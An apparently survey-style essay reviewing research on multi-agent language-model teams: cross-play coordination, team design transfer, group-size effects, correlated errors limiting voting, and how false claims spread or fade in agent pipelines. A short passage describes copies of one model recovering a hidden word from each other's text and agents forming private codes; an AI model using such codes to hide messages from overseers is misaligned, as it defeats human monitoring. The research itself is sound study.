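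The first two rows are established training methods for neural networks. High-entropy self-play adds randomness during training, and Off-Belief Learning limits how an agent interprets its partner's earlier moves. Their scores show that a good result between separate runs is not enough, because networks trained by the same method can be compatible with each other but with almost no other partners. High-entropy networks worked almost perfectly with one another but scored 4.4 with the bot that follows H-group.

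Giving Fable the written conventions raised its score with the H-group bot from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the bot's self-play score of 21.1. Its score with the bots trained on human games fell slightly. Written conventions help most when the partner follows the same ones.

The conventions can also lower the score of a model that cannot apply them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, scored 13.8 in self-play without the conventions and 1.5 with them. Stronger models also recalled the conventions better than they applied them. Four models earned 83–89% of the available points on direct questions about the rules but got only 42–75% of the worked examples right.

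The last row of the table shows a combination of the two approaches. Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network in self-play but added a penalty when its actions differed from those of Fable's program. The network kept the program's conventions and became much better at the game.

### Memory and shared training

These models may have read about the games during training. Both Claude models named all six OvercookedV2 layouts when Chirra and colleagues asked them. GPT-6 Astra named none and could not describe the coordination problem in any of them, but its programs beat every earlier method in cross-play. No model could draw a layout exactly. Chirra and colleagues conclude that memorised solutions alone are unlikely to explain the results.

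Astra's failure to answer is fairly weak evidence, because Calderon and colleagues found that models often store facts that they cannot recall when asked. Two new layouts provide a better test. On Block Grid, standard self-play agents scored 90 with their own partners and 31 with strangers, while Fable 5.1 scored 76 and 64, and Astra scored 74 and 66. On Pipeline Cook, the corresponding scores were 80 and 36 for standard self-play, 80 and 75 for Fable, and 81 and 77 for Astra. If the layouts were new, the training data could not have contained solutions to them, although general knowledge of Overcooked would still have helped.

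Separately written programs may not be independent, because the models learned from much the same text and may have similar ideas about what a partner means by holding up an onion. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that this may help the programs work together, and point out that people also rely on shared understanding when they cooperate with strangers. They did not measure how much it helps. Similar training can also give agents the same errors.

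Another experiment suggests that similarity between partners matters. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), one copy of a model writes a text that refers to a hidden word, and an isolated copy has to recover the word. Across seven models and 300 word pairs, copies of the same model could generally do this, though some models were much more reliable than others. Pairs of different models did consistently worse.

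### Why the two studies disagree

Stronger models account for part of the difference between the two studies. When Chirra and colleagues allowed Astra only one attempt, as in the earlier study, its programs still beat the best earlier training method in nine of ten settings. Revision also helped. Across three models and ten settings, revised programs scored higher in cross-play than the first ones submitted in all 30 comparisons, and higher than programs from single attempts in 25.

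The prompts in Chirra and colleagues' study may also have mattered, because they warned against private conventions that succeed only when both players use the same program. This warning resembles the written principle that made models choose the safe option in Cat & Dog. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely removed the wall in that game, but its programs did well in Grounded Coordination, which extends the same problem over many deliveries.

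In a further test, Chirra and colleagues changed only the objective, asking for the highest possible self-play score. The more capable models then scored higher in self-play and had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. A strong model can therefore write a program that works well with unfamiliar partners or one with a very effective private code, depending on the request. Developers who tune a team only on games among its own members may unintentionally encourage a private code.

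Weaker models did much worse with unfamiliar partners. In Test-time Wide, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 67 in self-play and 4 in cross-play. In Test-time Simple, GPT-5.5 fell from 127 to 33. Some of these models also struggled with the game itself, so poor coordination does not fully explain their low scores. The final programs produce no statements, and the study does not measure hallucination.

Step 3 therefore does not always hold for unfamiliar partners. A capable model can cope with a partner it has never encountered if it can reveal the facts, interpret a meaningful action or learn from feedback. But most of these partners were unusually accommodating because their instructions also told them to work with strangers. A colleague's agent that uses a fixed private code might not be as accommodating. Chirra and colleagues also warn that results in simulated games do not show that agents can work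 safely or effectively with people in real settings.

### Teams designed for one kind of task

Teams can have problems with unfamiliar tasks as well as unfamiliar partners. Some software automatically designs a team for a task, choosing the agents' roles and who sends messages to whom. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) tested whether these designs transfer to other subjects. They designed each team using up to 100 training questions from one of six subjects, then tested it on all six, keeping the underlying language model the same.

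One method, AgentDropout, starts with a densely connected team and removes links. Its team for legal questions answered 63.5% of them correctly and averaged 55.78% on the other five subjects. Teams designed for those five subjects averaged 56.3%, so the legal team lost only about half a percentage point by being used outside its field. These figures come from So and colleagues, who present the drop from 63.5% to 55.78% as a marked decline, but the other subjects are harder on average.

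Other designs clearly failed. A team designed for yes-or-no questions about common knowledge got 72.5% of them right, but scored below 1% on legal, detective and science questions. In one example, its last agent answered "True" to a multiple-choice question. Mixing subjects in the training questions did not consistently help. A team designed with all six subjects came close to the specialised teams, but with a different language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixed AgentDropout team scored 70% on law and less than 13% on four of the other subjects. Using 200 questions from a single subject instead of 60 did not consistently help either.

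To examine how the teams reached their answers, So and colleagues also had a language model classify the failures in 100 records of transferred teams at work. Of these failures, 59.1% fell into six categories related to roles or connections. For example, an agent assigned to check a colleague's work ignored that work and solved the problem again. Sometimes the final answer was still right because one agent could solve the problem alone, which So and colleagues call "illusory coordination".

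Their numerical measure of this is less convincing. It gives an agent a high score if its output resembles its role description and differs from the other agents' outputs, so agents that all reached the same correct answer would lose points. Across the six subjects, the measure had almost no correlation with accuracy. Their test of swapping components is more informative. When the researchers replaced a team's roles with roles from other subjects, accuracy fell by 13 points on average, compared with 1.24 points when they replaced only the connections.

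The study mainly shows poor coordination and team designs that fit badly. "True" is hardly a plausible answer to a multiple-choice question, and the six categories do not cover whether agents' statements were false. The gap is in the few dozen questions used to design the team. A developer can change those questions much more easily than a model's training data.

### Groups of different sizes

The number of agents can change a result even when the model and the task stay the same. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents met in random pairs and each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered the choices from its last five meetings. Nobody told the agents to agree as a group, but nearly all groups eventually settled on one word.

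The four models were Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all fairly old by now, and each group contained copies of only one model. Groups of 24 agents could strengthen a preference their members already had, develop one their members lacked, or reverse one. The individual models started with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

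Larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words, about 60% of three-agent GPT-4o groups chose the same word, compared with 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and 100% of groups of 1,000. A few early coincidences can decide the outcome in a small group, but they mostly cancel out in a large one, where the way agents respond to their memories gradually pushes the whole group in one direction. For another pair, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

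The agents earned points for agreeing and did agree, so this is not poor coordination. It is not hallucination either, because neither word was true or false. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" only for a difference between what the group settles on and what its members initially prefer. Their results are a reason to test a team at its intended size, since a trial with five agents may not predict what 100 will do.

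A thorough enough test of one agent could still have predicted these outcomes. For their large simulations, Flint and colleagues recorded how a model chooses in each of the 1,365 possible states of an agent's memory, then used only those records to calculate what a group would do. A test of a fresh agent covers only one of those states, the empty memory. An agent with richer messages and a longer memory has far too many states to list, so developers of real teams would usually have to run the group to see how it behaves.

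## Shared gaps and the limits of voting

According to the first half of step 4, the members of a team have gaps in the same places. If the gaps were in different places, the team could still do well. The simplest way to test this is to have agents answer separately and then vote, because a majority can correct one member's error only if most of the others avoid it.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose five agents answer a question with two options, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

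10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If agents make errors independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of nine is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right 98% of the time. This follows from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which also requires voters to be right more than half the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

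To measure how far agents fail on the same questions, score each agent 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The error correlation, r, is the correlation between two agents' scores across many questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use r to split shared error into two parts. For two agents with the same error rate p, the probability that both are wrong is

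p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two agents are each wrong 30% of the time (p = 0.3) and their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), both are wrong 9% of the time, which is the overlap expected by chance. If the correlation between their errors is 0.68, both are wrong 23% of the time.

In a team of N agents, the fraction that are wrong varies from question to question. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of that fraction as p(1 − p)/N multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)r. A team of independent agents with the same variance would have

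N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

members, which is the effective number of agents. Ten agents with r = 0.68 count as about 1.4. However many agents join, the number never exceeds 1/r, which is about 1.5 here.

The effective number is only a rough guide, because r describes pairs of agents and a vote depends on the whole team. Suppose three agents answer four questions. In one case, a different agent is wrong on each of the first three questions, and all three are wrong on the fourth. In another, a different pair is wrong on each of the first three questions, and all three agents are right on the fourth. Each agent is wrong half the time in both cases, and r is 0 for every pair. Yet the majority gets three questions right in the first case and only one in the second.

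Real models also fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of models would predict. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, whereas a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

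### Copies of one model

The simplest team consists of copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on two-option questions about common misconceptions. In each of three rounds, an agent saw the current price of each answer and bet if its confidence was higher than the price. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. The margins of error (5.2 and 1.7 points) overlap, so the result does not show that the team did worse, but the team fell far short of the 90% that a vote among ten independent agents would reach. Markets of 5 to 40 agents all scored between 66% and 70%.

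Copies of the same model made correlated errors even when the researchers ran them separately, so agents influencing one another through market prices was not the main reason for the shared errors. The average correlation in these separate runs was r = 0.68 across four small models, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral.

Copies of a model can fail together even though each samples its answer independently. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on seven questions out of ten and 10% of the time on the other three. One copy is right about 70% of the time overall, and the correlation r between copies is about 0.7. Adding copies makes the majority almost certain to be right on the first seven questions and almost certain to be wrong on the other three, so the team's accuracy stays at about 70%.

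*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in rough numerical estimates. After subtracting a model's average error on each question, the study found almost no correlation between the copies' remaining errors (−0.01 to 0.03). The average errors correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.7, even between different models, when the analysis limited the influence of extreme values. Averaging over more copies removes the random part of the error but leaves the part specific to the question.

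### Different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of different models. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on 12,032 harder questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

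After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on errors more often than other models did, by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. This measure differs from r because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and does not reflect how many there are. Random choice is a weak baseline for it, since test writers try to make some wrong options tempting.

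Forecasting studies report even higher figures. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively a single forecaster with some noise.

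The correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion. Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so two models' errors on the same question both include the same outcome. If half the questions resolved "yes" and two forecasters picked unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of shared error. Averaging the three forecasts would not remove that bias.

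Kohli (2026) measured r directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average r was 0.39, which gave the nine models an effective number of 2.2. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them.

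Studies of hallucination also find partial overlap. In *HalluScore* (2026), models from the same family tended to hallucinate on the same questions, with overlaps of about 62–70%, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%. Models that write code sometimes invent the names of software packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compared these invented names between pairs of models and found that, on average, both models had invented 22% of the names on their combined list.

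The table compares r for copies of one model, different models from one family, and models from different families.

| Study and task | Copies | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues, misconceptions | 0.68 | – | 0.40 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | – | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | – | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false claims | – | 0.36 | 0.26 |

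The tasks differ between rows, so comparisons within a row are safer. Replacing copies of one model with different models reduces r considerably, but a model from another company is often only slightly more independent than another model from the same company. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

### Whether missing data are the cause

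The coverage explanation makes sense in theory. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses several learners that share one set of training examples. Suppose a rare kind of case makes up one in 1,000 of the population. A random set of 1,000 examples contains none about 37% of the time. If five learners share a set with no such cases, they all have the same gap, and in the worst case they all fail. If each learner has its own set of 1,000, the chance that all five sets miss the rare case is 0.7%. One learner with all 5,000 examples has the same 0.7% chance of missing it, so the benefit comes from the extra data.

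Cohen and colleagues distinguish between errors caused by cases missing from the training data and errors caused by randomness in the training method. Running the method again on the same data can fix the second kind, but it doesn't add the missing cases.

It is much less clear whether gaps of this kind cause the correlations in real models. Spiro suggests overlapping data, similar later training and similar architecture, but the study cannot separate them. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of the modules that models invented for the programming language Rust came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other hallucinations. It suggests incomplete training data as a likely reason but does not test this. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found that two of its models invented 344 of the same names, but could not determine whether this was due to common training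 data or similar naming habits.

Training after pretraining can also raise r. Tulu 3 is a family of open models with versions released from several stages of training. Begin and colleagues compared versions from before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, r rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and in the 70-billion-parameter model it rose from 0.47 to 0.75. The pretraining text was the same before and after, so a gap in that text cannot explain the increase.

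A higher r between copies can simply mean that a model repeats itself more consistently. The larger Tulu model also became more accurate, from 68% to 78%. When the researchers made Llama's choice of tokens more random, without changing the model or its data, r fell from 0.85 to 0.54 while accuracy dropped by only two points.

Two other studies looked for signs of missing knowledge in models' errors. *HACK* (2025) found that Mistral, Llama and Gemma models differed in which facts they knew. Among questions that two models both had the knowledge to answer, they still tended to hallucinate on different ones. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, reasoned that if models lack some piece of knowledge, their answers to the questions that depend on it should be right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference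 for certain answer letters, mainly from one very small model. After Ali removed that effect, only a marginal pattern remained.

None of these studies isolates the effect of training-data coverage. That would require training otherwise identical models on data with known gaps, then varying how much the gaps overlap. Without such an experiment, it is unclear whether shared errors come from missing facts, from facts that many models store but often fail to recall, or from falsehoods they all learned.

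### Hard questions and the choice of baseline

Models can also seem to share errors simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two agents, neither affecting the other, are each right 95% of the time on the easy ones and 45% of the time on the hard ones. Each is right 70% of the time overall. The correlation (r) between their errors is still about 0.30, because both make most of their errors on the hard questions.

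*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applies this objection to the data that Kim, Garg and colleagues used. Jo and colleagues fitted a statistical model from educational testing that gives each language model an ability and each answer option a difficulty, then measured how much agreement it left unexplained. The excess agreement shrank sharply on both leaderboards, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

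This does not prove that the models are independent, because the researchers have to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model in the data has the same gap, the method classes the affected questions as hard and detects no remaining correlation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed uncorrelated. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models, which got some of the "hard" questions right. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement without treating the models as correlated.

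Jo and colleagues found the models on the HELM leaderboard too alike to determine whether there was real excess agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, however, the models' clusters matched their developers and model families better than their skills, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some real excess agreement.

The baseline makes little difference to someone running a vote, since the vote fails whenever most members get a question wrong, whatever the reason. It does matter for the coverage explanation, because a question may be hard because the training data say little about it, because it needs a long calculation, or because its wording is misleading, and a difficulty score does not distinguish these causes. Kohli tried to allow for difficulty by using how much people disagreed about each pair of sentences. With that adjustment, independent votes would have been right about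 94% of the time, and difficulty explained only 7–14% of the shortfall. But the pairs that people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for a model.

### When mixing models helps

Mixing models helps most when they are about equally good. Chen formed all 455 trios from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

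Chen then chose six models of similar accuracy and compared their votes with repeated answers from the best of them. The mixed group had an r of 0.42, against 0.80 for the repeated answers. With three votes on each side, the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average, and it scored higher in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

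A lower r does not guarantee fewer shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues used readings of models' internal activity to judge whether they accepted a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of taking the readings, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Improving each checker's accuracy can reduce shared errors more than lowering r does. By the formula for shared error, two checkers that each accept 20% of false claims, with r = 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Cutting r to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping r at 0.36 and cutting each checker's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

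Developers can build somewhat more reliable voting teams by measuring how models differ than by choosing different brands. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They compared the models using file compression, since two texts with a similar structure compress better together than apart. Teams of five chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable teams, and slightly more right ones. The prompts were unrelated to the ten tests on which the teams voted.

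Giving copies different instructions is easier, but the benefit is doubtful. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, assigning roles such as sceptic or domain expert cut r from 0.60 to 0.44 but did not clearly improve accuracy. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested different problem-solving strategies on competition mathematics and found that they did not help, while using a more capable model did.

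In some tests, nearly every question is answered correctly by at least one model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper infers that the group "knows" the answer but cannot identify it. Guessing could produce a figure close to 98.4%, since at least one of 15 models choosing at random among four options would be right 99% of the time.

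Chen tested models on 79 graduate-level science questions, and at least one model picked the right option for every question. When Chen removed the options and required written answers, all the models failed on the same ten questions. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make team members appear to fill one another's gaps when some of them are only guessing.

The first half of step 4 is therefore nearly right for copies of one model, because they have the same knowledge and differ only by chance. Different models share many errors, but far from all, and we don't know how many of the shared errors come from shared gaps in training data.

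### Designs that assume independence

Some designs aim for very high reliability by having many agents vote on every small step of a job. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes one named after a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. Software divides a job into small actions, and five agents carry out each one. A program groups answers with similar meanings and accepts the answer from the largest group, or adds up to eight more agents if the vote is close. According to the paper, agents that are each wrong 5% of the time have an error rate of 0.11% in teams of five and 3.4 per million in teams of 13.

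These figures depend on errors being independent, which is the paper's first listed assumption. The stated justification is the use of different random seeds and token-sampling settings, but those affect only the random part of the error. The paper presents 3.4 defects per million as a result from three business uses, but according to its appendix the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", so they are calculated rather than counted from observed errors. For 13 agents the formula gives about one defect per million, so 3.4 appears to be the target.

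Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors, in which the team's error rate is at most

(1 − r) × (rate if independent) + r × p

The paper puts r at about 0.08 for models from different families, far below the 0.26 to 0.46 in the other studies. Even with r = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the formula allows about 4,000 defects per million. To guarantee 3.4 per million with 13 agents, r would have to be below about 0.00005. The paper instead gives 0.99 as the highest tolerable value for a team of 11, which is inconsistent with its formula.

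Voting can still remove many random slips, such as a copying error that one agent makes and four avoid. But no vote can select a right answer that no agent gave. For 3.3% of the questions in Chen's easier mix, all 15 models were wrong. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, reporting that voting failed in their tests when a task was ambiguous or needed specialised knowledge that none of the agents had.

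## How a false claim spreads or dies out in a team

Agents that answer separately and then vote can make the same errors, but they cannot pass errors to one another. In most teams, though, each member reads what the others have written and builds on it. According to the second half of step 4, a false claim that enters such a team will tend to spread. It might instead die out, since every new reader has a chance to notice that it is wrong.

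### A threshold for spreading

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. The team works in rounds. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim may pass it to any agent that reads its messages, with probability β for each reader. Adopting a claim means stating it or relying on it, so an agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it. An agent may also drop the claim, with probability δ, because it forgets, corrects itself or checks a source. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i holds the claim in one round, the probability in the next round is

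(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim but picks it up from at least one colleague.

While the claim is rare, it grows or shrinks each round by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the communication graph, which records who reads whom. If every agent reads the same number of colleagues, ρ is that number. The claim spreads early on if βρ is greater than δ.

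If five agents with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5 all read one another's messages, ρ is 4 and βρ is 0.8, so the probability that an agent holds the claim is at first multiplied by 1.3 each round. If they form a ring in which each agent reads only its two neighbours, ρ is 2 and βρ is 0.4, so the probability is multiplied by 0.9. In the ring, a starting probability of 1% falls to about 0.35% after ten rounds. In the fully linked team, growth slows as fewer agents remain to be convinced, and the formula levels off with each agent holding the claim about 31% of the time, so crossing the threshold does not mean that the whole team ends up convinced.

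The threshold is not much use for a one-way pipeline. No message returns to an earlier agent, so the pipeline's eigenvalue is zero and a false claim can't spread indefinitely, but it can still reach the last agent. If each agent passes the claim on with probability 0.92, it gets from the first agent to the fifth in 0.92⁴, or about 72%, of runs.

### Tests of the model and a defence

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from recorded runs of teams with four layouts. Adoption rates ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, but correction rates were only 0 to 0.025. Any team in which a message can return to its sender has an eigenvalue of at least 1, so at these rates all such teams are far above the threshold. The model's curves closely matched the recorded ones, but this is modest support because the researchers could adjust both rates for each layout. They describe the threshold as a heuristic for early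 analysis, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

They also gave one agent a plausible but outdated claim in each of six popular frameworks for building agent teams. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the claim, and some of those teams included a reviewer. In the two frameworks where a manager directs several workers, a claim that began with the manager reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other.

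These runs probably exaggerate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the first agent received the claim from a source it had good reason to trust. In a separate test, the false claim arrived as a plainly worded message during the work. It seldom reached the team's final output, although it did 46.7% of the time in one combination of framework and task. Claims that the researchers had made look credible usually reached the final output. Hallucinations probably reach it at a rate somewhere between the two, since they are plausible by definition but nobody has designed them to persuade.

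Xie and colleagues argue that errors become harder to reverse as work continues. They measure this by counting the rounds of contaminated work before someone steps in, and the count rose from 1.0 when the correction came at the second step to 3.9 when it came at the sixth. This count would rise even if late corrections were as easy as early ones.

The proposed defence is a program that sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims, and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that the record supports and returns any that contradict the record to the sender for rewriting. It labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them, depending on how strict the user wants it to be.

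Across three frameworks, the defence's fastest setting kept the false claim out of the final output in 89% of runs. The strictest setting did so in 94%, but used 2.7 times as many tokens for each usable result. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, the claim stayed out in 32% of runs. When the program detected false claims but didn't block them, it stayed out in only 3%, about the same as with no defence. The checks used a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a real team may not have one that covers its work.

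### A score that falls along the chain

False claims can also fade without any special defence. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents write about ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. In the 250 three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the third. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, and the quality of the writing declined slightly with each handoff.

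Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next to find out why.

| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Left it as it was | 21.3% |
| Softened it | 19.4% |
| Deleted it | 11.4% |
| Made it worse | 7.3% |
| Distorted or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed the meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

Correction was much more common than amplification, but some of the improvement came from agents writing less. Shorter answers may have scored better because of how the score is calculated. It combines each claim's similarity to a list of reference facts with a language model's judgement, rather than measuring the percentage of claims that are false, so a true detail missing from the list can look unsupported. An agent that leaves the detail out then improves the score but makes the answer less informative.

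Part of the fall in the score could come from a difference between models, since the averages for each model show that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and Llama 3 always went third. In other runs with the order changed, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it went last, compared with 0.418 when it went first. Working from earlier answers therefore seems to account for a little over half of the fall. Some of this effect may not require a second agent, because a single model scored 0.371 after revising its own answer.

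### Planted errors that become harder to find

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a more worrying result from a team of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent copied figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked that the report was consistent. Each agent received only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, most of them by 15–40%, and looked for the errors at every later stage.

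In their example, the researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, and the writer blames the rise on disrupted supply chains. The reviewer, who has no source documents, approves the report. Anyone with the accounts could have checked the original figure in seconds, but the supply-chain explanation is much harder to check.

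When GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, it flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output. Its detection rate fell to 60.4% after the analyst, 53.2% after the writer and 50.9% after the reviewer. The detection rate of a program that compared the figures with the correct ones also fell as the work progressed, from 91.9% to 67.1%.

However, an error can go undetected because it is well hidden or because it is no longer there. When Singh and Pawar ran a similar team on a different model without any checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report. Most of the others disappeared when the writer turned the calculations into prose. If the first team lost errors at a similar rate, this could explain much of the fall in detection. But a false growth rate can remain after the figure it was calculated from is gone, so 60.7% may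 understate the damage.

Comparing each agent's figures with the correct ones after every handoff reduced the share of errors that survived to 16.2%. With the same comparison at the end of the pipeline, 58.4% survived. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the check at the end could not correct the errors it found, so their experiment partly compares correcting errors with noticing them. They also report that 89.3% of errors escaped the last of the three handoff checks. This appears to be a share of all 346 errors, only about a quarter of which were still in the text by then.

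### Why the two results differ

The tasks probably explain most of the difference. An agent that rewrites an account of photosynthesis may recognise a mistake because it was trained on many other accounts, but an agent that receives a company's costs without the filings usually has nothing to compare them with. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* also had the original question and every earlier answer, whereas the reviewer in the financial team had only the finished prose.

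The measures differ too. An average score over all claims can improve when an agent adds safe statements, even if the original error stays in the text. Counting planted errors avoids this problem but misses any new errors that the agents introduce.

A planted error could be easier to catch than a natural one. Models often err on the same questions, so the next agent may be prone to the same hallucination and find it convincing, whereas a random change to a figure is not a mistake it is especially likely to make. But a planted error could also be harder to catch, because researchers tend to plant errors in figures that the rest of the work depends on, while many natural errors are in passing details that a later agent drops.

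Testing the same errors in both kinds of team, with and without the source documents, would separate these explanations, but neither study did this. Their results are compatible if false claims fade when later agents have their own knowledge of the subject and persist when they do not.

### Effects on finished work

A false claim in a message matters less if the team still completes its task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs on six tests of practical work, including web research, software repair and financial analysis. The 260 configurations tested used the same prompts and tools and a matched computing budget.

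The largest improvement was on financial analysis, where a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The largest decline was on a Minecraft crafting task, where agents working independently lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. The average change across all teams was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues trace these extremes mainly to whether the work can be divided. In the financial task, agents could research regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. In the game, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. It also used much of its budget on messages.

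The same study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator reduces this to 4.4 times. These factors estimate, from the tokens in the records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They cannot be ratios of wrong final answers, because single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, and 17.2 times that is more than 900%.

| Design | How the agents work | Tasks completed | Trace-level factor | Failure rate relative to one agent |
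|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Alone | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | Separately, with their outputs joined at the end | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | By discussion among equals | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | Under a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | Under a coordinator, with some direct messages | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The last column comes from the overall success rates. Kim and colleagues put this task-level factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher but still far below 17.

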